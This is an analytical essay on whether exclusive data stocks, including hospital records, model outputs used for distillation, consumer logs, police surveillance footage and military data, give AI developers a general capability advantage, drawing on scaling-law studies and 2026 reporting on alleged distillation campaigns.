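A specialist model is most likely to lose its advantage in reasoning and reading comprehension, because developers of general models improve these for all their customers. BloombergGPT beat older models at answering questions about financial reports, then trailed GPT-4 by 33 points. The data's owner can specialise the next general model, but the same data may add less to a stronger one. In the German experiment, the medical corpus added 6.2 points to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 3.0 to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

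## The conditions for a private data stock to give a broad advantage

An organisation can hold data that nobody else has and still build a model no better than its rivals'. To get from "X holds unique data" to "X will have generally stronger AI", one needs five premises:

1. The stock teaches skills that public data has not already taught.
2. Many unlike tasks use those skills.
3. Rivals have no substitute, whether public, bought or synthetic.
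4. The stock is large enough to matter in a leading developer's training run.
5. The holder can lawfully and technically train on it.

The argument fails if any of the five premises is plainly false. Most of them can be partly true, though, in which case the advantage is smaller or shorter-lived.

### The strongest objection to each premise

Private data is often unique, but a model can usually learn the same skills from other data. For example, a bank's ledgers appear nowhere else, but adding up a ledger is the same skill at every bank. The Norwegian publishers' archive helped a model trained from scratch but added almost nothing to a model that already had broad pretraining.

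The requirement that many tasks use the skills makes it even harder for the skills to be new, because the more kinds of work use a skill, the more people write about it or demonstrate it in public. Both requirements can be met only if something has kept a widely useful skill out of public text. One owner may control every example, the people who have the skill may never write down how they use it, or the skill may be beyond what most people can write.

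A substitute for the archive only has to teach the same skill, even if the data looks quite different. Rivals can look for one in public pages, commission it from experts or generate it by computer. This takes time, and a lead of a year or two is worth a lot in this industry, but the advantage is temporary.

The main obstacle to lawful and technical use is that holders of unusual data are seldom leading AI developers. If a hospital group or a shipping company gives its archive to a leading developer, the developer gets most of any gain in general capability. Privacy law is another obstacle. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. A model trained on private records may also reproduce them in its output, in which case the holder could not safely sell it.

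### How much 10 billion tokens are worth

The objection to the premise about size is that a private archive can be tiny compared with a general model's pretraining data. Alibaba pretrained its open Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). An archive of 10 billion tokens, roughly 75,000 books, is about 0.03% of that.

If each archive token taught the model only as much as an ordinary one, the archive would barely improve it. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with the corrected constants, adding 10 billion tokens to a 36-trillion-token run lowers the loss by about 0.000002, compared with a gap of 0.026 between Gopher and Chinchilla. The run is about 25 times longer than Chinchilla's, so the formula is only a rough guide, but no plausible correction would make the archive's effect large. To help as much as 1% more general text, each archive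 token would have to teach the model as much as 36 ordinary ones.

Some tokens may well be worth that much, so a small share alone doesn't rule out a broad advantage. A developer can also repeat scarce data. Twenty passes, about the most that Sedova and colleagues found useful, would raise the archive's share to 0.56%. The later stages of training also use far less data than pretraining, so a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour at that point. But a tiny share can also have no effect, as when Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn biographies that fell below a threshold share of the mixture.

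Size is therefore a serious objection to archives of ordinary prose and records, but a much weaker one to data dense in worked methods.

### A century of one hospital's records

Suppose a large hospital has kept every note for a hundred years, with 30,000 admissions a year at 5,000 tokens each and 300,000 clinic visits a year at 500 tokens each. That makes 300 million tokens a year and 30 billion over the century, or 0.08% of the Qwen3 training run. The estimate is generous, since doctors in the 1930s wrote short notes by hand that would need transcribing.

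Private medical records contain facts that no public source has, but they teach a model few new skills, because doctors already publish case reports and textbooks. Doll and colleagues found 7.3 million medical documents in one public web collection. Medical skills also seem to help mainly within medicine. When Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pretraining data, scores in distant subjects barely changed.

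A hospital's records would probably give it a better model of its own patients but very little broader advantage. The best argument for a broader advantage is that the records show what later happened to patients. A developer could turn them into forecasting problems, such as predicting from a patient's notes in 1975 whether that patient would have heart disease by 1995, and check the answers. Practice at weighing incomplete evidence might help the model outside medicine. But forecasting problems about weather, prices or elections are freely available, so a rival who wanted the general skill would not need the hospital's records.

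### One firm that owns all source code

The imaginary firm that owns all the world's source code does much better. Because no public code exists in this scenario, its archive teaches skills that rivals' data mostly does not. The archive is also large enough. Code made up 17% of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, or about 2.6 trillion, which is 260 times the size of a 10-billion-token archive.

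Rivals could not replace a large private stock of code by hiring programmers. Ten thousand programmers who each wrote 50 lines a day, at about ten tokens a line, would produce 1.25 billion tokens in a working year. They would need more than a century to match the 139 billion tokens of code that Aryabumi and colleagues filtered from one public collection. Generating code is more promising, because once a rival's model can write even poor programs, the rival can run them, keep those that work and train on them. Mathematics texts and pseudocode would also teach a model some of the same step-by-step reasoning. The lead of the firm that owned the code might last several years, but it would not be permanent.

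The breadth of that lead is harder to judge. In experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, code improved reasoning in ordinary language by only 3.4%, and large shares of code in the training data badly damaged factual knowledge. But a model that programs well can write software for many other jobs, including calculation in science and business, so the advantage would be broad but stronger in some kinds of work than others. It also depends on owning all the code, because a software company that owns only its own repositories has a small sample of a kind of data that is publicly available.

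### The strongest model's worked solutions

Suppose a developer holds every solution that the world's strongest model has produced, with the reasoning written out. This is the hard case because the private data isn't confined to one subject. Users bring the model contracts, proofs, broken software and holiday plans, so the solutions use skills required for many tasks.

There are several reasons to expect such a collection to transfer broadly. The solutions spell out procedures, the kind of material that Ruis and colleagues found most influential on reasoning. Many are better than the solutions people post publicly. Whoever can query the model can also choose questions that produce examples of the skills another model lacks, which isn't possible with an archive of old documents.

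The collection is much more useful to a rival than to its holder, whose model can already do what the solutions demonstrate. The holder can still gain by having the model attempt each problem many times and training on the successes, but that is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The collection's main value to the holder is therefore in protecting a lead that came from other sources, mostly compute, research and earlier data.

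Rivals can also run the best open models and train on their outputs, which partly substitute for the private stock. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows this. The private stock therefore gives an advantage only to the extent that the strongest model's solutions are better than those of the best open model.

### What distillation can pass on

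Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, gives an estimate of how much ability such solutions carry. DeepSeek's report on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one, DeepSeek trained it directly by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. In the other, the model learned from R1's worked solutions, part of a set of 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for all its distilled models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

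| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after its own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B after training on R1's solutions | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap to R1 in mathematics and 66% in programming, but only 43% in science, where knowledge matters more. These gains are large given that R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the student. The comparison may overstate the advantage of distillation a little, since DeepSeek may have tuned the direct training less carefully.

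Much smaller sets also work. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with solutions from a Google Gemini model. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 8 to 17 out of 30, and its accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 49% to 60%. Part of the gain came from a rule that made the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped early.

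A thousand solutions can't contain much of what a model needs to know about science, so the student must have had most of the ability already. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence. A model trained on solutions with wrong answers was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on correct solutions, while shuffling or deleting the steps reduced accuracy much more. The student seems to learn a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back.

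The best-known evidence against distillation is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On factual questions, however, more imitation data did not close the gap with ChatGPT and sometimes widened it. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge.

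These results are compatible with the later ones. The 2023 imitators were small, had weaker pretraining and were trained mostly on finished replies, while the 2025 students were stronger and were trained on long chains of reasoning. The sceptical finding still holds for knowledge, so a developer with poor pretraining can't reach the frontier by buying outputs alone. For a developer with a good pretrained model, worked solutions are the best example so far of a small data stock with broad effects.

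### Harvesting at scale in 2026

Leading American developers spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese rivals of collecting such solutions without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

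The requests focused on the abilities customers value most in Claude, including programming and using software tools. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a checklist, producing grades that serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access limits to collect outputs, according to Just Security.

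The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The two periods overlap, so either traffic rose steeply over the summer or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens. That is only 0.4% of the tokens in the Qwen3 run, but the number of exchanges is almost 200 times the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's distillation set.

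US security agencies went further in September, when a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The abilities it lists for DeepSeek range from legal work to creative writing, which fits the idea that outputs carry general capability. Some of the details are doubtful. The advisory dates DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has made public.

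China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times' request for comment, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

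US officials had said that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a record. Outside researchers also complained that the officials had offered no evidence.

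The dates make it very unlikely that K3's pretraining relied on Fable's outputs, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on them. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their 1,000 solutions in only 26 minutes on 16 chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

A developer also can't keep this stock entirely private while selling access to it, because every customer receives a copy of part of it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that direct harvesting may be simple to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent someone from buying other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did something similar by passing their own customers' live conversations through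 Claude and training on the replies.

Anthropic and the agencies count accounts, exchanges and tokens, which measure how much the labs collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses. A firmer estimate would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the harvested outputs and one without. Only the accused labs could run that experiment. Until then, DeepSeek's published comparison is the better guide. It suggests that a lab with strong pretraining could gain a lot in mathematics and programming, and less in subjects that depend on knowledge.

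## Consumer and surveillance data

Online shops, search engines and social networks hold far more data than any hospital, and police forces hold footage from street cameras. What a model could learn from these records depends on their form. A behaviour log lists what a person clicked, watched or bought. Posts and conversations are language, and contain explanations and arguments as well as small talk. Video shows what people look like and how things move. The holder gets a broad advantage only if a model can learn new skills from the records that are useful for many tasks, rivals have no substitute, and the holder has enough data and can lawfully train on it.

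### Predicting clicks and purchases

Behaviour logs are large enough to matter. For *Scaling Law for Recommendation Models*, Shin, Kwak and colleagues (2021) at Naver, a South Korean internet company, collected two years of activity by 11 million users of a search engine and a shopping site. After removing repeats they had 50 billion tokens, or about 4,500 per person. At that rate, a billion users would supply 4.5 trillion tokens, an eighth of Qwen3's pretraining data. Logs are also hard to copy, because outsiders can't see what a platform's users clicked. It is much less clear that logs teach skills that other tasks need.

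Companies use logs mainly to train recommendation models, which predict whether a person will click on an advertisement or watch a video. Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, studied click prediction at Meta, the owner of Facebook. They varied data and model size over three orders of magnitude each, and compute over five, and fitted

L = α · x^−β + γ

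The loss above the floor, L − γ, is proportional to x^(−β), where L is the loss on unseen examples, x is the amount of data, parameters or compute, and γ is a floor that no amount of x can lower. For data, β was between 0.09 and 0.12, so ten times as many examples removes 19% to 24% of the loss above the floor. In Hoffmann and colleagues' law for text, the exponent for data is 0.37, so ten times as much text removes 57% of the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data. Adding parameters hardly helped, so Ardalani and colleagues recommended collecting more data until someone designed a better model.

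In *Kunlun*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a model on more than 70 billion examples from the company's advertising business. They measured normalised entropy, which is the model's loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average click rate. On this measure, their design beat an older Meta model by 0.31% when each prediction took 6 billion operations and by 0.79% at 180 billion. *Kunlun* also reports a 1.2% improvement in Meta's "topline metrics" after deployment.

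*LLaTTE* (2026) reports a similar power law for advertisements. Lengthening each user's history improved predictions most per unit of compute. Describing each item's content, instead of giving only its ID number, made every other kind of scaling more effective. With only the number, a model must learn what the item is from who clicked on it.

Gains from further tuning are small. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes 34 revisions of Meta's advertising models, which lowered normalised entropy by 0.66% on average and produced a cumulative online gain of 0.36%. Such improvements can earn a great deal at Meta's scale, but these results all concern predicting what people do with advertisements.

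Economists have also found limited returns to more data. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues examined Amazon's weekly forecasts of product sales. Forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew longer, but by less and less. Adding more products in the same category mostly made no difference. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Chiou and Tucker studied what happened when search engines changed how long they kept users' logs, such as when Yahoo cut retention from 13 months to 90 days. They found little evidence that shorter retention made searches less accurate. Old logs may be the least valuable, so this doesn't show that a search engine could do without logs.

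### Do logs help with anything else?

Training on customer logs from some services can improve recommendations on others. Shin and colleagues trained a model to recognise when a search history and a shopping history belonged to the same person, then used its numerical summary of each user for new tasks. On a standard ranking measure, it beat the best existing method by 14% at recommending web cartoons and 6% at recommending travel. On a different company's online marketplace, the gain was about 2%. The advantage is broad across shops and services, but all the tasks involve predicting what a person will choose next.

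A stronger test is to train a language model on user logs and measure its other abilities. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes such a model from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The developers represented each video, advertisement or product as a short sequence of new tokens, so that a user's history could be processed like text. They then continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a mixture of these histories and general text. The standard version was trained on 32 billion tokens covering about 160,000 users, and the Pro version on 130 billion tokens covering about 20 million users.

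Both versions set new records on recommendation tests. On ten sets of Amazon reviews, the accuracy of the top ten suggestions was 26.8% higher on average than that of the next best method. General ability mostly declined, as these percentages for the 8-billion-parameter models show:

| Test | Original Qwen3 | Trained on logs | Trained on more logs (Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
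| Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Academic knowledge | 72.4 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Following instructions | 85.8 | 78.9 | 76.3 |
| Programming | 54.8 | 49.1 | 46.7 |

The developers tried to limit the loss of general ability by mixing in mathematics, code and medical text, fine-tuning on general tasks, and then using the original Qwen3 as a teacher to restore what the model had lost. They blame the remaining losses partly on a lack of variety in the general text. Some of the loss probably comes from continuing to pretrain a finished model, whatever the data, and the report does not compare the model with one given the same extra training on ordinary text. Still, training the Pro version on data from far more users did not improve general scores.

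The report also fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law to the Kuaishou data and found a data exponent of 0.19, about half the corrected value for text. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) argues that raw user logs are too flawed for even the best model design to scale predictably. Scaling on the Kuaishou data was smooth, but the developers had first added captions and written portraits of users.

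Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vela*, report the most favourable result for logs. They took the records of 100,000 users of a large social media platform and split each into a visible history and a hidden future. The model read the history, typically 50,000 to 80,000 tokens long, and answered questions such as which products the person would buy next. The hidden future supplied the correct answers to these predictive questions. The model also had to summarise the person's interests or explain a choice, and another AI model graded those answers against a checklist.

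They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. In one, a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters wrote the training answers, and about 75,000 passed the filters. In the other, the small model learned from its own best answers, 9,375 in all. The table shows the change in score, in points:

| Test | Answers from the larger model | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the platform's users | +11.5 | +2.0 |
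| Four other tests of understanding users | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Competition mathematics | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.6 | −2.0 |
| Following instructions | +6.7 | +1.7 |
| Learning from a supplied text | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Learning from everyday material | +5.6 | +0.7 |
| Average of the five general tests | +4.0 | 0.0 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that real behaviour can improve the broader intelligence of language models. But most of the general gain probably comes from distillation, since a much larger model wrote the answers. The smaller number of examples in the second experiment can't fully explain the difference, because only 4,700 of the larger model's answers raised the general average by 1.6 points. To separate the effect of the behavioural data from that of distillation, the researchers would need to train on the larger model's answers to the same number of ordinary questions.

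Logs may still contribute something, because many tasks require reading a long, messy history and working out which parts matter. The largest gains were in following instructions and learning from everyday material. The same 2.4-trillion-parameter model wrote the training answers and graded the two tests of learning from context, so part of the gains on those two tests may reflect a shared style. Fixed rules scored the other three general tests.

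Even on questions about the platform's own users, the private data gave only a modest lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a general model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 64.0, against 63.0 for the fine-tuned Qwen model. A version of the Qwen model that also had reinforcement learning on the platform's tasks reached 66.2. The fine-tuned model is 80 times smaller than Kimi K3 and must be much cheaper to run, so the platform gained a cheaper model for its own tasks rather than a generally better one.

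### Posts, conversations and video

Posts and messages contain far more of the skills that language models need. If a billion people each wrote 100 words a day, they would produce about 47 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3 was pretrained on. But the public web already contains an enormous amount of similar writing, and most private messages are short and ordinary. Companies also cannot read some messages. Meta, for example, cannot read personal WhatsApp messages because they are end-to-end encrypted.

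Meta's Llama models allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Meta said it trained Llama 3, released in 2024, without Meta user data. For Llama 4, released in 2025, it listed public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI assistant among the training sources. Llama 4 did not overtake the best models from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. The two generations differed in many other ways, so the posts may have helped a little, but not enough to make up for Meta's other disadvantages.

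Conversations with AI assistants are more promising training data than messages between friends. Users bring real tasks, explain what was wrong with an answer and ask again, so the logs contain both problems and judgements of the answers. Yin and colleagues' experiments suggest that such judgements are useful for training on open-ended tasks. But every leading developer runs its own assistant, and a company can get such logs only by building a model that people want to use. The logs are therefore more likely to help leading developers stay ahead than to help a shop or social network catch up.

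Video could teach a model how objects move and how people carry out physical tasks, which text describes poorly. Google owns YouTube and has confirmed that it trains AI models on some YouTube videos. Rivals can watch most of the same videos, and the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of them to train GPT-4. Google therefore has better, though not exclusive, access and a stronger legal position. Its Gemini models are among the strongest, but Google also has huge computing resources and a large research staff, so the models' performance isn't enough to show how much YouTube data contributes.

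Company rankings give little support to the idea that consumer data determines general capability. Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 leads Epoch AI's index, has never run a social network, a shop or a video site. OpenAI had no large consumer service before ChatGPT. Meta has had billions of users for more than a decade but does not lead the index. A platform's data may still be useful for its own products, or for models that make images and video, which the index does not measure.

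### Police cameras and facial recognition

Surveillance footage meets the exclusivity condition better than most consumer data, because companies can usually get it only from the state. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines how access to such footage affected Chinese facial recognition firms. A firm that wins a police contract may receive video of faces from many angles, sometimes with names attached, and use it to train a recognition program. The firm can then reuse the data or the program in a commercial product, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

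A search of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 matched 28,023 public security contracts to at least one of 7,837 facial recognition firms identified in business databases. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

The study measured innovation by counting the new software products and major upgrades that Chinese firms must register with the government. A neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled products sorted the software by intended customer. One commercial product, for example, is a "visual recognition system for smart retail".

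The police contracts do not record how much footage each firm received, so Beraja and colleagues estimated it from the number of cameras. Using 5,837 camera purchase contracts, they counted the high-resolution cameras that governments in each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had bought by the date of the police contract, and divided by population. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. They used cameras per person because a dense network films the same face many times, which makes better training data.

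A simple comparison of firms with and without police contracts would mislead, because strong firms win more contracts and a contract also brings money, reputation and connections. Beraja and colleagues instead used a triple-difference design. They compared each firm before and after its first contract, compared firms that got contracts at different times, and compared data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. In simplified form, the equation is

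y = β₁ · (T × Data) + β₂ · T + α + γ + ε

y is the number of commercial products a firm has released so far. T marks each half-year before or after the firm's first police contract, with a separate β₁ and β₂ for each. Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. α absorbs anything that affects all firms in a given half-year, such as national AI policy, and γ absorbs each firm's permanent traits. ε is the remaining error. β₂ captures the change in output that follows any police contract, and β₁ captures the extra output that follows a data-rich one.

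Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the design would otherwise predict. After a data-rich contract, the increase was 1.9 products larger (95% range roughly 0.8 to 2.9), a difference equal to 20.2% of the firms' output before their contracts. Software for government customers also rose by an extra 2.9 products, or 51.9%, so work for the state did not crowd out commercial work.

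The main threat to this result is that better firms may have won the data-rich contracts. Those firms were older, had more capital and had already produced more software. But before the contracts, the two groups' output followed similar trends, and controlling for age, capital, funding and earlier output barely changed the estimate. The result also held after excluding contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, after excluding contracts from a firm's home province, and among firms whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary. In the last case, a new contract should be a weak signal of the firm's quality but would still bring data.

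Part of the benefit could have come from learning to handle large datasets. Firms with data-rich contracts did release more software for storing and transmitting data. When Beraja and colleagues controlled for how much of this software each firm had made before the contract, the effect on commercial products hardly changed. They conclude that the footage itself, or the programs trained on it, accounts for an important part of the gain.

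The design is careful, but the outcome is the number of products, not their quality. The neural network also identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, so some government software might have been counted as commercial. The result was the same under stricter thresholds for the commercial label, so misclassification probably doesn't explain it.

A more important limit is that software for recognising shoppers is closely related to software for recognising suspects. The study gives good evidence that the benefits of exclusive state data extend to related products within the same firm. It did not test whether the firms became better at language, mathematics or anything else outside their business. It also compared Chinese firms with one another, so the extra 1.9 products don't measure a lead over foreign companies.

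### The claim of a Chinese data advantage

Many people argue that China's size and surveillance will let it win the AI race. As Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* summarises the argument, the United States limits how it collects data on its citizens and China does not, so China will feed more data into its systems and build more powerful AI. The argument treats all data as interchangeable, so that a country with more of it can build better AI for any purpose.

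Several specialists rejected this view. In 2019 Matt Sheehan, then at the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, divided data into five dimensions, as the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reports. He judged China and the United States equal in quantity, with China ahead in depth, meaning detail about each person's activities, and in access, and the United States ahead in quality and diversity. For example, almost all of WeChat's billion users were Chinese, whereas Facebook and Google had users all over the world, and a program trained only on Chinese faces might fail on others. The scores in Sheehan's framework are informed judgements, not measurements.

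Samm Sacks of the think tank New America added in the same article that computing power, talent and the kind of data could matter as much as the amount. Sacks also worried that the myth would discourage American privacy laws. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the point most relevant to transfer when he said, according to CSET, that data is not "a general-purpose resource".

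Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, questioned whether China's data was unusual. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) compares China's database of more than a billion face images with the FBI's, which has more than 640 million faces. Ding thought that observers exaggerated China's strength in AI generally. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), he estimated that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. He gave several reasons, including the burden of censorship and commercial targets that left companies such as Alibaba and Tencent less room to experiment.

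Neither side's predictions have held up completely. China has no general lead, but *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, an August 2026 *New York Times* analysis by Pierson and Wang, describes its low-cost models as performing nearly as well as more expensive American ones. Sceptics who thought China's overall position was weak therefore underestimated how quickly its developers would catch up. They look right about data, though, because the companies that caught up are mostly not the ones with the most records of people.

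*Vela* tests the general ability of models from three of the leading Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 62.6, Alibaba's largest Qwen model 61.7, and a much smaller DeepSeek model 60.8. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek started with a large shopping or social platform. The facial recognition companies that Beraja and colleagues mention, such as Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision, are not among the leaders in language models, although some had years of government contracts.

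Alibaba owns Taobao and Tmall, two of China's largest shopping sites, but there is little evidence that their records have improved its Qwen models. The Qwen3 report describes adding synthetic text and text extracted from documents to the training data, not shopping records. If shopping records had given the models an unusual understanding of people, the effect should appear in tests of predicting and describing users. The largest Qwen model averaged 49.5 on four such tests, and Kimi K3 averaged 50.7. Qwen led at predicting purchases by 0.6 points, which is too little to show a benefit from shopping data. The retail business probably helped Qwen more by paying for computers and researchers.

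Sheehan's judgement that China was ahead in access has held up less well. Pierson and Wang report that China's data is held in separate silos by different departments and companies. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told them that Chinese laboratories struggle to find enough useful data, and that this is one reason they rely so heavily on distillation. China can therefore collect more records than any other country and still have AI developers who are short of data, because the police, shopping sites and AI laboratories do not share what they hold.

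China's National Data Administration plans to break up data silos by the end of 2028 and to create high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including science and manufacturing. Its plan also calls for "expert-type data annotation" to replace cheap manual labelling, and asks universities to teach it. American developers already buy expert-annotated data from companies such as Mercor. The plan's priorities suggest that Beijing is more concerned about a shortage of expert work than of consumer clicks or camera footage.

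The plan also calls for China to share datasets with the rest of the world, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already offers a large collection, WanJuan, for free download. Data that anyone can download gives no lasting technical lead, but it can influence models' answers. Pierson and Wang describe a study in *Nature* that found ChatGPT and Claude answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers think this is probably because much of the models' Chinese-language information comes from Chinese state media.

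## Military and industrial data

Armed forces and factories hold data that is harder to copy than shopping records or street footage. Rivals can't film a past battle, and most readings from a production line never leave the plant. But exclusive data gives a broad advantage only if the other premises also hold, and for military and industrial data they mostly don't.

### What armed forces hold

Satellites and aircraft supply images. Listening stations record radio traffic, phone calls and radar pulses. Drones send back video, supply units log parts, fuel and repairs, and analysts write classified reports. The table gives rough answers for how each stock does on the five premises:

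| Data stock | Teaches new skills | Many tasks use them | Rivals lack a substitute | Large enough | Holder can train on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Some | No | Partly, since companies sell similar images | Yes | Partly |
| Intercepted signals | Some, such as rare dialects | Some | Partly | Yes | Partly, because of privacy law |
| Drone video | Yes, for combat scenes | No | No, if they fight in the same war | Partly | Yes |
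| Logistics records | Few | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Classified reports | Some | Yes | Partly | No | With difficulty |

Ukraine's drone video is the best documented of these stocks. The Jerusalem Post reports that the government's Avengers AI Labs platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield images, mostly from the army's DELTA battle-management system. The images come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The ministry gives no figure for the same systems without the data, so the 70% doesn't measure how much the data helped.

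The collection is small compared with the data used to train general models. At about 1,000 tokens per image, it comes to 5 billion tokens, or 0.014% of Qwen3's pretraining data. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a larger dataset that includes more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Nvidia has said that it drew on 20 million hours of video to train its Cosmos models, which generate video of physical scenes, and 500,000 hours is 2.5% of that.

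Other armies can also get similar footage. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the larger dataset, from the company Enabled Intelligence, is open to NATO and Ukrainian users. Russia has its own platform for sharing combat data with drone developers, and more than 40 organisations have joined it, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the state-run outlet Sputnik. Russia and Ukraine film the same front, so each has a close substitute for the other's video. Armies that have not fought recently lack one, and Ukraine's partners may keep a lead over them in recognising and tracking targets.

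Classified reports have the best chance of improving general capability. A good intelligence report explains how its writer weighed incomplete and conflicting evidence. Later events often show whether the writer was right, so these reports, like a hospital's old notes, could become forecasting problems with known answers. But there are few of them. The *Washington Post* found in 2010 that American analysts were publishing about 50,000 a year. At 5,000 tokens each, twenty years of reports would total 5 billion tokens, half the size of the archive that had a negligible effect on a leading model's loss.

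Secrecy also makes reports hard to train on. Agencies restrict each report to people who need it, and a model trained on all the reports might reveal one team's sources to another. Fortune (2026) describes this as an extreme case of a problem any organisation faces when it trains a model on confidential data.

Intercepted conversations could teach a model dialects that people seldom write down, which would also help with civilian translation and speech recognition. But law and policy limit the use of such data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a contract US officials described in May 2026 will keep an AI model from being used on Americans' data. Logistics records are easier to train on, but planning supplies takes much the same skill in an army as in an airline, and a model can already learn it from public textbooks and software.

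### General models adapted to military work

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). All four started from the general models they already sold. The planned uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

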